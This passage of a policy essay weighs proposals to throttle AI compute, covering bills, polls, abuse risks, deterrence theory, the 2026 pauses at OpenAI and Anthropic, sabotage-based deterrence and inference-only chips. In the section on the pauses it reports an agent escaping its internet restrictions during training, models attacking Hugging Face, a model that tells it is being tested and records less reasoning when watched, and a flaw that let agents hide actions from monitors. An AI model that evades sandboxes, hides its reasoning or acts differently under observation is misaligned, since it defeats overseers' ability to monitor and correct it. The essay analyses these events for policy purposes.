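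Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, Diario TI reports, though he doesn't say where the thresholds should be. Anthropic's June 2026 framework does use compute to help decide which companies a law should cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants the government to review these numbers at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities.

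Altman and Brockman want limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, with the limits rising as safety methods and human abilities improve. They suggest measuring progress with a combination of perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and other tests. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence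 Control Question* (2026).

The strictest approach is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. Companies that broke the law could be forcibly dissolved, a punishment the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors define superintelligence as AI that exceeds people in most areas of thinking or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to a press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

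The definition is a weakness in a law with 20-year prison terms, because people should be able to tell in advance whether they are breaking it. Researchers may disagree about whether a model could disempower humanity, and may find out only by building it. A FLOP limit is a poorer measure of danger but makes it much clearer what is illegal.

None of the three proposals is a throttle. Amodei's comes closest to a backstop, since regulators could stop the training or internal use of a dangerous model. But they would act on one model at a time, and the developer could use its chips for another. If several developers were approaching the same danger, regulators would have to block each model separately.

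Any of these ideas would have trouble becoming law. As Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

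Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, doubts that enough Republicans would support strong rules without another shocking incident. But he sees signs that milder measures, such as kill switches and better whistleblower protection, might win large majorities. He also urges people to draft good laws now, because after a disaster the public may be furious and legislators may know little about AI. Drafting early would also make a throttle more legitimate, because legislators can weigh its drawbacks and limits more fairly before an emergency than in the week after one.

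### What Washington and Beijing have said

Trump would probably veto such a law, because he opposes slowing AI down. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have meant AI in general, since he said in the same speech that US documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

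China's reaction to Amodei's September essay was hostile too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The article fits China's official position, though it is not a government decision. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said all countries should have equal rights to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to obstruct others.

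Beijing has some grounds for its complaint. Amodei wants American rules paired with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. China objects mainly to limits that one country imposes on another, so its objection would apply much less to a throttle that bound both countries equally. Neither government has publicly offered to accept such a throttle.

### What the polls show

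Americans support AI rules much more than their president does. From 25 April to 5 May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 US adults to choose between two priorities. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while nine percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. Both surveys came before the Hugging Face attack, and opinion may have changed since. According to figures Wiblin cited after the 2026 elections, 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too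 quickly and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly.

These answers suggest that legislators could prepare for a slowdown without defying public opinion. They are much weaker evidence of support for a throttle, because Gallup's respondents had to accept only slower progress, not the loss of a service they already use. Someone who wants safety rules might still object if a chatbot stopped working or became ten times as expensive. The questions also didn't specify who would give the order, and people who trust Congress with that power may not trust the president or an international body with it.

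A better poll would describe a specific throttle, such as a 90 percent cut in compute for one year, and tell respondents which services might stop and who would decide. It would also need to survey people outside the United States, because a majority of Americans can't consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria.

### The risk of abuse

One objection to a throttle is that the power to switch off compute would attract people who want to misuse it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. A government with a register of chips and a way to disable them could cut off, or threaten to cut off, the cloud provider of a newspaper that criticized it.

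Making the regulator independent may not prevent this. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, note that the Trump administration questioned the independence of enforcement agencies and fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. The two commissioners sued, claiming their removal was unlawful.

Supporters of a throttle can reply that advanced AI could itself give a government or company enormous power, and that limiting its development would reduce this danger. But this is true only if the government has to limit its own chips too. If the army and the security services were exempt, a throttle would weaken everyone except the people most able to use AI for repression.

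The objection is much more serious for hardware controls than for rules on how companies use their compute. When inspectors have to visit a site and the owner can challenge them in court, abuse is slow and other people see it. A built-in switch could disable millions of machines within days without anyone entering a building.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five criteria for any policy on the pace of AI. One is that the policy should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. The paper recommends starting by giving the government more information and expertise, and by developing ways to verify agreements.

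### Rules that suit the leading companies

Other critics worry more about the companies than about the government. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would crush new companies, which can't afford the lawyers and auditors that Anthropic can. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset its client.

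Companies can also use weak rules to prevent stronger ones. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei asks for much more and says federal law should leave states free to go further. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong laws anyway, and says the company could prove him wrong by backing a bill based on the essay.

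Brennan and her colleagues give an earlier example. When opposition to facial recognition grew in 2019, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. With Microsoft's support, Washington state then passed a law that made audits optional, although many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using the technology.

Exempting small companies would answer part of this objection. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating large developers as companies, as the United States does with banks and insurers, instead of regulating individual models or their uses. A start-up would then face no extra costs until it had grown large.

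The form of a throttle's limit is just as important, because the same percentage cut can force a small company out of the race while leaving a large one in it. Suppose every company had to switch off 90 percent of its chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so it would keep about 170,000, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 100 to 230 days at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed. A newcomer with 200,000 would keep 20,000 and need more than two years for the same run.

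A flat limit of 200,000 H100-equivalents per company would have the opposite effect. OpenAI would lose 88 percent of its fleet, while the newcomer would lose nothing. Incumbents therefore have reason to prefer a percentage limit, so it matters who takes part when officials choose between the two. A flat limit would also allow more companies to approach the frontier, which could make a dangerous model harder to prevent.

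### Deciding for the rest of the world

A throttle that treated companies fairly could still be unfair to some countries. If the United States and China agreed on one, a hospital in Kenya might lose access to an American model it relied on, though no Kenyan had a say in the decision. The Sanders–Casar bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through agreements with other countries and measures such as export controls.

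A few people are already making the decision for everyone, though. If AI could kill people in Kenya, the companies that build it and the governments that permit them are exposing Kenyans to a risk they never accepted. Refusing to throttle needs justification just as much as throttling does. Which choice needs the stronger justification depends partly on what people would lose. A pause in building new models takes away nothing that anyone already has, whereas a near-total throttle could end services people depend on.

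Other countries could also have a role short of a veto. The two powers could let any state join the agreement, publish the evidence for a throttle, and give members a vote on extending it. They could also promise not to reduce foreign users' share of the available compute. These concessions would slow negotiations but might make the agreement easier to enforce, because countries with a say would have less reason to shelter hidden data centres.

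### Which safeguards would help

An all-or-nothing trigger, like the one in Buterin's plan, prevents officials from sparing their friends or punishing their enemies. But they can't spare hospitals either, which makes the burden much harder to justify, so such a trigger would suit a last resort better than an early response.

Buterin would let any one of three international bodies start the pause, which raises the risk of a needless one. Suppose each body independently has a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year and a 70 percent chance of recognising a real danger. If one body is enough, there is a 5.9 percent chance of a needless pause each year and a 97 percent chance of stopping a real danger. If two have to agree, those chances fall to about 0.1 percent and 78 percent. A compromise would let one body start a short pause but require a second to continue it.

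Expiry dates work only if the people who benefit from a power can't renew it alone. Under US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The MIRI draft's 30-day emergency limits are better in this respect, because neither the United States nor China could extend them alone. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger legislative majority for each extension of emergency powers, rising from 60 to 70 and then 80 percent. A throttle law would also have to specify how the limits end, since lifting them all on one day could cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

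With published criteria, companies know what to avoid and the public can see whether officials are following the rules, but such criteria are hard to write for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that triggers based on training compute may go out of date quickly, and that a regulator may struggle to update them. Capability tests track the danger more closely but are easier to dispute. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so approving models individually could end up giving official approval to companies that continue dangerously. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

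One option is to publish a list of the kinds of evidence that could justify a throttle and say how many are required. For example, a throttle might require both a confirmed escape by a model and a finding by independent evaluators that its developer could not contain it. This would prevent officials from ordering a throttle on a hunch and companies from avoiding one by doing well on a single measure.

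Courts may be too slow to approve a throttle in advance, but they can review one soon afterwards. The steel case took less than two months, which is short compared with a one-year throttle. The law could let an order take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it within, say, 30 days. Judges would need access to secret evidence, as well as technical advisers who don't work for the companies or the agency. Courts could also review a refusal to act, so that people who thought officials were ignoring the published criteria could make them explain the refusal.

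## When is a threat to throttle credible?

Developers would ignore a throttle law, even one passed by Congress and upheld by the courts, if they expected officials to back down. If they believed officials would act, they might take enough care that officials never had to use the throttle. The economist Thomas Schelling explained what makes threats credible in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a study of bargaining written with nuclear weapons in mind.

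### Threats and commitment

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it. A parent who cancels the family holiday because the children fought loses the holiday too, and children who understand this may fight anyway. A threat therefore deters only if its target expects that the threatener, once defied, would rather carry it out than back down.

A government can make its threat to throttle more credible through commitment, which means deliberately making it hard or impossible to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to stand and fight. A government could commit itself with a law under which the throttle starts automatically unless the legislature votes to stop it.

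The other way to make the threat credible is to make throttling less damaging to whoever threatens it. Schelling would call the result a warning, because the threatener is only announcing what it would want to do anyway. Warnings are more dependable than commitments, since a legislature that wrote an automatic trigger can repeal it once the damage becomes clear.

For a government that has made no commitment, a threat to throttle is credible when:

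harm averted > cost of throttling − what a substitute preserves

The harm averted is the damage the government expects from AI without the throttle, minus the damage it expects with it. A substitute is anything that still supplies part of what the throttle takes away. Any penalty for backing down, such as public anger, adds to the left side. Developers respond to their own guesses about these quantities, so a government that would throttle but keeps its reasoning secret may deter nobody.

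Schelling also recommended dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. A government could threaten a developer with losing 5 percent of its compute for every month it ignored a safety order. The government would lose little by making each cut, and after the first one the developer would have good reason to expect the next. This approach suits a danger that builds up over months, but it would be too slow for a model that was already escaping.

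### The same threat with and without a substitute

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model escapes and the government considers a near-total throttle for six months. Its advisers think the throttle would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 3 percentage points, so it would avert $300 billion in expected harm. It would cost $500 billion, mostly in lost services.

| | No substitute | With a substitute |
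|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Cost of throttling | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| Preserved by the substitute | $0 | $250 billion |
| Remaining cost | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| What the government prefers | To back down | To throttle |

The substitute has to preserve more than $200 billion to change the government's choice. A substitute that preserved $150 billion would reduce the loss, but the threat to throttle still wouldn't be credible.

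Suppose a developer is deciding, before any escape, whether to skip some safety tests. Skipping them would earn it an extra $20 billion but create a 50 percent chance of an escape, and a throttle would cost it $60 billion. If the government has a substitute, the developer's expected loss from a throttle is $30 billion, which is more than the $20 billion gain, so it runs the tests. If there is no substitute, the developer expects the government to back down, so it skips them.

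A credible throttle can still fail to deter if it punishes every developer for one developer's mistake. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that some rival's model will escape and trigger the throttle, whatever our developer does. Running the tests then lowers our developer's chance of being throttled from 70 percent to 40 percent. That reduction is worth $18 billion to the developer, less than the $20 billion it gives up by testing. To restore the deterrent, the government could cut the careless developer's compute first or for longer.

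### What a throttle would cost a government

If a government throttled all AI chips, the first complaints would come from the people and businesses that had lost a service. Their losses grow as companies use AI for more of their work. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that governments would struggle to reverse. A threat that is credible today could therefore stop being credible within a few years, unless substitutes improve as fast as dependence grows.

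A second cost of throttling is lost investment. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4 percent of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of output growth. American businesses invest roughly 14 percent of output, so these two categories were more than a quarter of business investment.

The 92 percent overstates how much growth a throttle would remove. The categories include a lot of equipment and software unrelated to AI, and much of the equipment was imported, so part of the spending supported other countries' output. Furman also noted that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. He guessed that this might have offset about half of the loss. But his figures predate 2026, when OpenAI alone roughly tripled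 its compute budget.

The losses would also be concentrated in particular places. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes a data-centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Pike County, Ohio, expected to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. OpenAI has an interest in generous estimates, but Ohio's members of Congress would certainly hear about those jobs before voting for a throttle. Savers would notice the losses too, because seven technology companies, most of them large buyers or sellers of AI computing, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index at the end of 2025.

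Armies and intelligence agencies now use the same models as everyone else. According to *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, Anthropic had reportedly placed about six engineers with the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. So the US government will cut off access abruptly when it sees a security reason. But this order didn't affect access for Americans or the agency, so it is weak evidence of whether officials would accept similar losses at home.

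The last drawback of throttling is that rivals who keep going would gain ground. Alberto reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes this will see every month of a one-sided throttle as a gain for China. An agreement with China would remove most of this drawback, but only if each side could also credibly threaten to resume racing after a breach. In Gan's model, that threat is not credible when a race is dangerous enough.

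A limit on training alone would avoid some of these drawbacks because the public would keep its existing models, as Rodriguez (2026) points out on the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Military users could keep theirs too. Investment would suffer less than under a full throttle because data centres could still serve customers, though investors who had paid for much better future models would lose money. The limit would not reduce the harm of falling behind if rivals kept training.

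A government therefore needs far less of a substitute, or none, to credibly threaten to stop training. But if a dangerous model already existed, the government would have to cut inference as well, and the full harm from lost services would return.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

No government has threatened a throttle, so the nearest evidence comes from companies that promised to restrain themselves. A promise to pause, like a threat to throttle, is credible only if whoever made it will prefer to carry it out when the time comes.

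Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world might be no safer if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The new policy still requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" when it is ahead of other developers, according to an appendix quoted in *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This duty ends when the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when it no longer has a lead.

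In the post's scenario, Anthropic's safety evidence fails while the company is two months ahead. Anthropic delays, but it loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day and probably looks for the cheapest repair that would let it resume. The scenario is fictional and the figure is a guess, but the condition above would imply the same pressure on any company whose costs mount daily while the danger stays uncertain.

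OpenAI's safety framework has contained a similar exception since 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. Under the framework, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the decision. Rodriguez reads the clause as an admission that no company wants to slow down first, since each week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers.

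She expects this pressure to get worse as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A company that paused for a month today would fall about a month behind, but the same pause might put it several months behind a rival that had fully automated its research. Company pledges would then become less credible just as recursive self-improvement made them more important.

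In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American, the company believes a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part. Dario Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Zvi Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would recognise that point or why it would then stop.

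### Three pauses in 2026

Judged only by these pledges, neither company should have slowed down while its rivals kept going. Both did.

| | OpenAI, announced in August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | An agent got round internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot | No incident; a stricter standard for security and alignment |
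| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| Length | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Work on less capable models | Small-scale research and customer products |
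| What followed | The largest run restarted on 28 August; Astra came out in September | Training resumed on 1 October after repairs | Training due to start in January 2027 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. The company then let each kind of work resume only when it judged that work safe. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. Customers noticed much less, since products and other research continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

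Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, did not join OpenAI's slowdown. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had publicly said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the restart of the largest run and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Rodriguez, who is less impressed, says the researchers who tested Astra found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. When a company can end its own pause, the strictness of the pause depends on how much evidence of safety the company requires.

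The repairs were also incomplete. On 20 September, less than a month after the largest run restarted, an agent in training escaped its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped more this time, pausing training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which suggests that the pause barely affected its public services.

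OpenAI used those days to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and several routes to the live internet, which the company then closed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reported further weaknesses on 22 October. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

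In November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify, and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing what standards other developers follow.

Anthropic's delay is the longest of the three, and the hardest to judge because it isn't over. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, and Mynavi News reports that it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

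Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. It also reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. There, Anthropic said it had put off pretraining "for more than a month" and listed slower progress as a risk to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, but it was not a new sacrifice in November. Anthropic also still had new products to sell, having released two models on 9 November.

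The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is not good evidence that a pause costs a company nothing. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Investors were also reacting to other parts of the essay. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

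The pauses show that a company will sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI had a strong reason of its own, since another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harm to its systems. But each pause lasted only weeks, and none took away the services that bring in revenue. The pauses are good evidence that a short stop to training can be practical, but they provide almost no evidence about a throttle that would remove 90 percent of compute for a year.

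### Deterrence by sabotage

A government might instead threaten its rivals' compute and leave its own alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

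Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have reason to stop a rival from racing towards superintelligence. Everyone is in danger if the rival loses control of its AI, and if it keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave other states at its mercy. Those states could secretly degrade its training runs, hack its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them. A state that expected this would not attempt to dominate through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the AI powers, and that voluntary pauses by companies can't change it.

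MAIM avoids the main weakness of a throttle because it stops only the rival's chips. The saboteur's hospitals and businesses keep their AI services, so the saboteur doesn't need a substitute for them. But the rival could retaliate, for example by sabotaging the saboteur's data centres or starting a war. The threat is credible if the saboteur fears the rival's AI more than it fears retaliation.

Several of their recommendations would make the threat less damaging to carry out. If states built data centres far from cities, an attack would kill fewer people. If rivals could see into each other's data centres, they would be less likely to attack a harmless project. A published ladder of responses, from minor interference to physical attack, would let a state begin with a step whose consequences it could accept, much as Schelling advised.

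In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. They argued that mutual assured destruction deterred attacks by promising retaliation, whereas MAIM would require a state to strike first, in peacetime, against a project that had not yet harmed anyone. A leader might hesitate to start a war over a forecast, and a rival who expected that hesitation might ignore the threat.

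It is also hard to say what would justify an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised this problem in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). David Abecassis, who worked on the MIRI draft treaty, argued that if states waited until AI was rapidly improving itself, they might have too little time to notice and respond. An earlier red line would leave more time, but it would also forbid work that looks much less dangerous, so a violent response would be harder to justify.

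Sabotage may not achieve much either. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within about a year. A corrupted training run can restart from a saved copy, and a state that expects attacks can spread its chips over more sites. Bombing chip factories would do more lasting damage, but most of the leading ones are in Taiwan and supply both sides.

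MAIM could deter even with vague red lines, since nuclear powers also live with them and a rival doesn't need to be certain of an attack to be deterred by it. But a vague threat can fail if it is misunderstood, and here the result could be a war. A throttle that both sides agreed to and could check would be safer. The possibility of sabotage might even encourage them to agree, since each would rather switch off its own chips on known terms than have the other do it.

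### Could a disaster make the threat credible?

Governments sometimes shut down important activities with no substitute ready. Within hours of the first attack on 11 September 2001, US officials ordered all civilian aircraft to land. In spring 2020, governments closed schools, shops and offices to slow COVID-19, and British output fell by about a fifth in one quarter. A year earlier, anyone who had studied the economic cost of such closures would probably have dismissed a threat to impose them as empty.

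Opponents of the substitute argument can say the same of AI. Once a model had killed people or shut down a power grid, the government's estimate of further harm would rise sharply. In the worked example, the government would throttle without any substitute if it believed throttling would cut the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points instead of 3, since the expected harm averted would then be $600 billion. Public anger would also make it harder for officials to do nothing. If developers foresee this, the threat deters them today.

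Past shutdowns are good evidence that a threat of a short throttle is credible, but weaker evidence for a long one. US airliners began flying again two days after the September 11 attacks. Most countries relaxed their first Covid-19 lockdowns within months, while the virus was still spreading. Japan kept nearly all its nuclear reactors off for years after the 2011 Fukushima accident, although they had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. But Japan had gas, coal and oil plants that could replace much of the lost power, though importing the fuel was expensive.

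A disaster also has to make the public demand action while a throttle can still avert much of the harm. The July attack on Hugging Face was visible and alarming, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but Washington still ordered no halt. A worse incident might change that, but some dangers would be less visible. A company could automate its research and lose control of the result gradually, with no single event that made the public demand action. Or a dangerous model might already have copied itself to thousands of small computers, in which case throttling data centres would avert much less harm.

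Anger doesn't give a government the legal power or the working switches to throttle compute either. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts took about eight months to pass after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd–Frank Act on banking took 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimates four to six years from the start of such an effort to an enforceable rule, once the agency has its budget and staff. That is one person's estimate, and governments moved much faster in 2001 and 2020, but they used powers they already had over airports and public health. No US agency yet has such a power over AI training, so the missing law, as well as the missing substitute, gives a developer reason to doubt the threat today.

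## What would count as a ready alternative?

A government can prepare a substitute before an emergency, just as it can pass the missing law. A substitute makes a threat to throttle more credible by preserving some of what people would otherwise lose. To do that, it has to pass four tests when officials cut the compute:

- It supplies benefits that people value, such as help with coding, translation or medical research.
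- It is safer than whatever it replaces.
- It works on the necessary scale on the day people need it.
- It doesn't restart the race to build more capable AI under another name.

These tests can conflict. A model that can plan a laboratory's experiments would be very valuable during a throttle, but it might also be able to improve AI systems.

### Wider use of existing models

A limit on training would leave today's models in use. Rodriguez argues in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that these models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy. Semafor's *View* agrees that they could support years of growth, but says this would take more data centres. Neither gives figures, and businesses may be slow to find uses for any model.

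Developers could provide much of the extra capacity from chips they now use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that devotes 64 percent of its compute to improving capabilities and 19 percent to serving customers. In the paper's illustration of a slower pace, the share for capabilities falls to 19 percent and the share for customers rises to 51 percent. The company would then have about 2.7 times as much compute for its customers without buying more chips.

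A cut in all chips is harder to make up for. If OpenAI had lost 90 percent of its 2025 fleet, it would have kept 170,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the roughly 850,000 it used for inference. To answer as many requests as before, it would have needed to stop all research and move its customers to a model that used a fifth as much compute per answer. Smaller models may be almost as good for drafting a letter, but programmers and researchers would notice the difference.

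Existing models are safe only by comparison with more capable ones. Some of them attacked Hugging Face. Rodriguez also reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning after testers told it that someone was reading it. A cautious government might therefore plan to rely on older models that had been widely used for some time without serious trouble. Existing models also write code for AI researchers, so making them more widely available could speed up whatever research the throttle still allowed.

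### Chips that can't train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under this pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which could run approved models but would be of no practical use for training. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. Krueger (2026), a co-author of the paper, adds in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that nobody could use the new chips to advance the frontier, even after stealing them or smuggling them abroad.

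The idea relies on a difference between running a model (inference) and training it. During inference, a request passes through the model in one direction, and the model's internal numbers, called weights, stay the same. During training, the chip also has to repeatedly work out how each weight contributed to the model's errors and then change the weights. A chip that lacks the operations for this, or that stores its weights in a form nobody can rewrite, can't practically train a model.

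The Toronto start-up Taalas has already built a chip with permanent weights. The HC1, described in AI Central's *Hardwired*, has Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. Taalas claims, based on its own measurements, that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. The HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of that memory wouldn't limit production.

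But Llama 3.1 8B has only 8 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so at the same density it would fill about 84 such chips. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* points out that a built-in model also can't be corrected or replaced without a new chip. This would matter less commercially during a pause, when no better model would be about to appear. It could matter a great deal for safety, because if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its users might have to keep using a flawed model or switch off the chips. The HC1 has some rewritable memory for small add-ons that adjust the model, which might allow minor repairs. Someone could use the same memory to make a model more dangerous, so the chips would have to reject add-ons that regulators hadn't approved.

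Most chips sold for inference wouldn't qualify. For example, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Jalapeño, the inference chip OpenAI designed with Broadcom, isn't optimised only for OpenAI's models. A chip that can run many models can also run an unapproved one. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so a developer could use such chips to generate a new model's practice attempts and need far fewer training chips to update its weights. A chip with one model permanently built in mostly prevents this, because it can't run the updated version.

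Limiting the connections between chips might also make large training runs impractical, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chips with built-in networking limits don't exist yet. It adds that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Managing the old chips

If factories could switch to inference-only chips without losing output, and the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, the new chips would match today's entire stock nine months after deliveries began. Owners could then retire all their old chips and still have as much capacity as they do today. This timeline is optimistic because engineers would first have to design and test chips for models much larger than Llama 3.1 8B.

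Until then, inspectors would have to check that the old chips were only running models. They could record a data centre's answers, pick some at random, and run the same requests again on a trusted machine. If the answers didn't match, the chips might have been doing something else. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a high standard for such checks. Its author would be confident that they slowed training substantially only if inspectors could do at least one of the following:

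- account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory;
- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase the progress of a secret training run;
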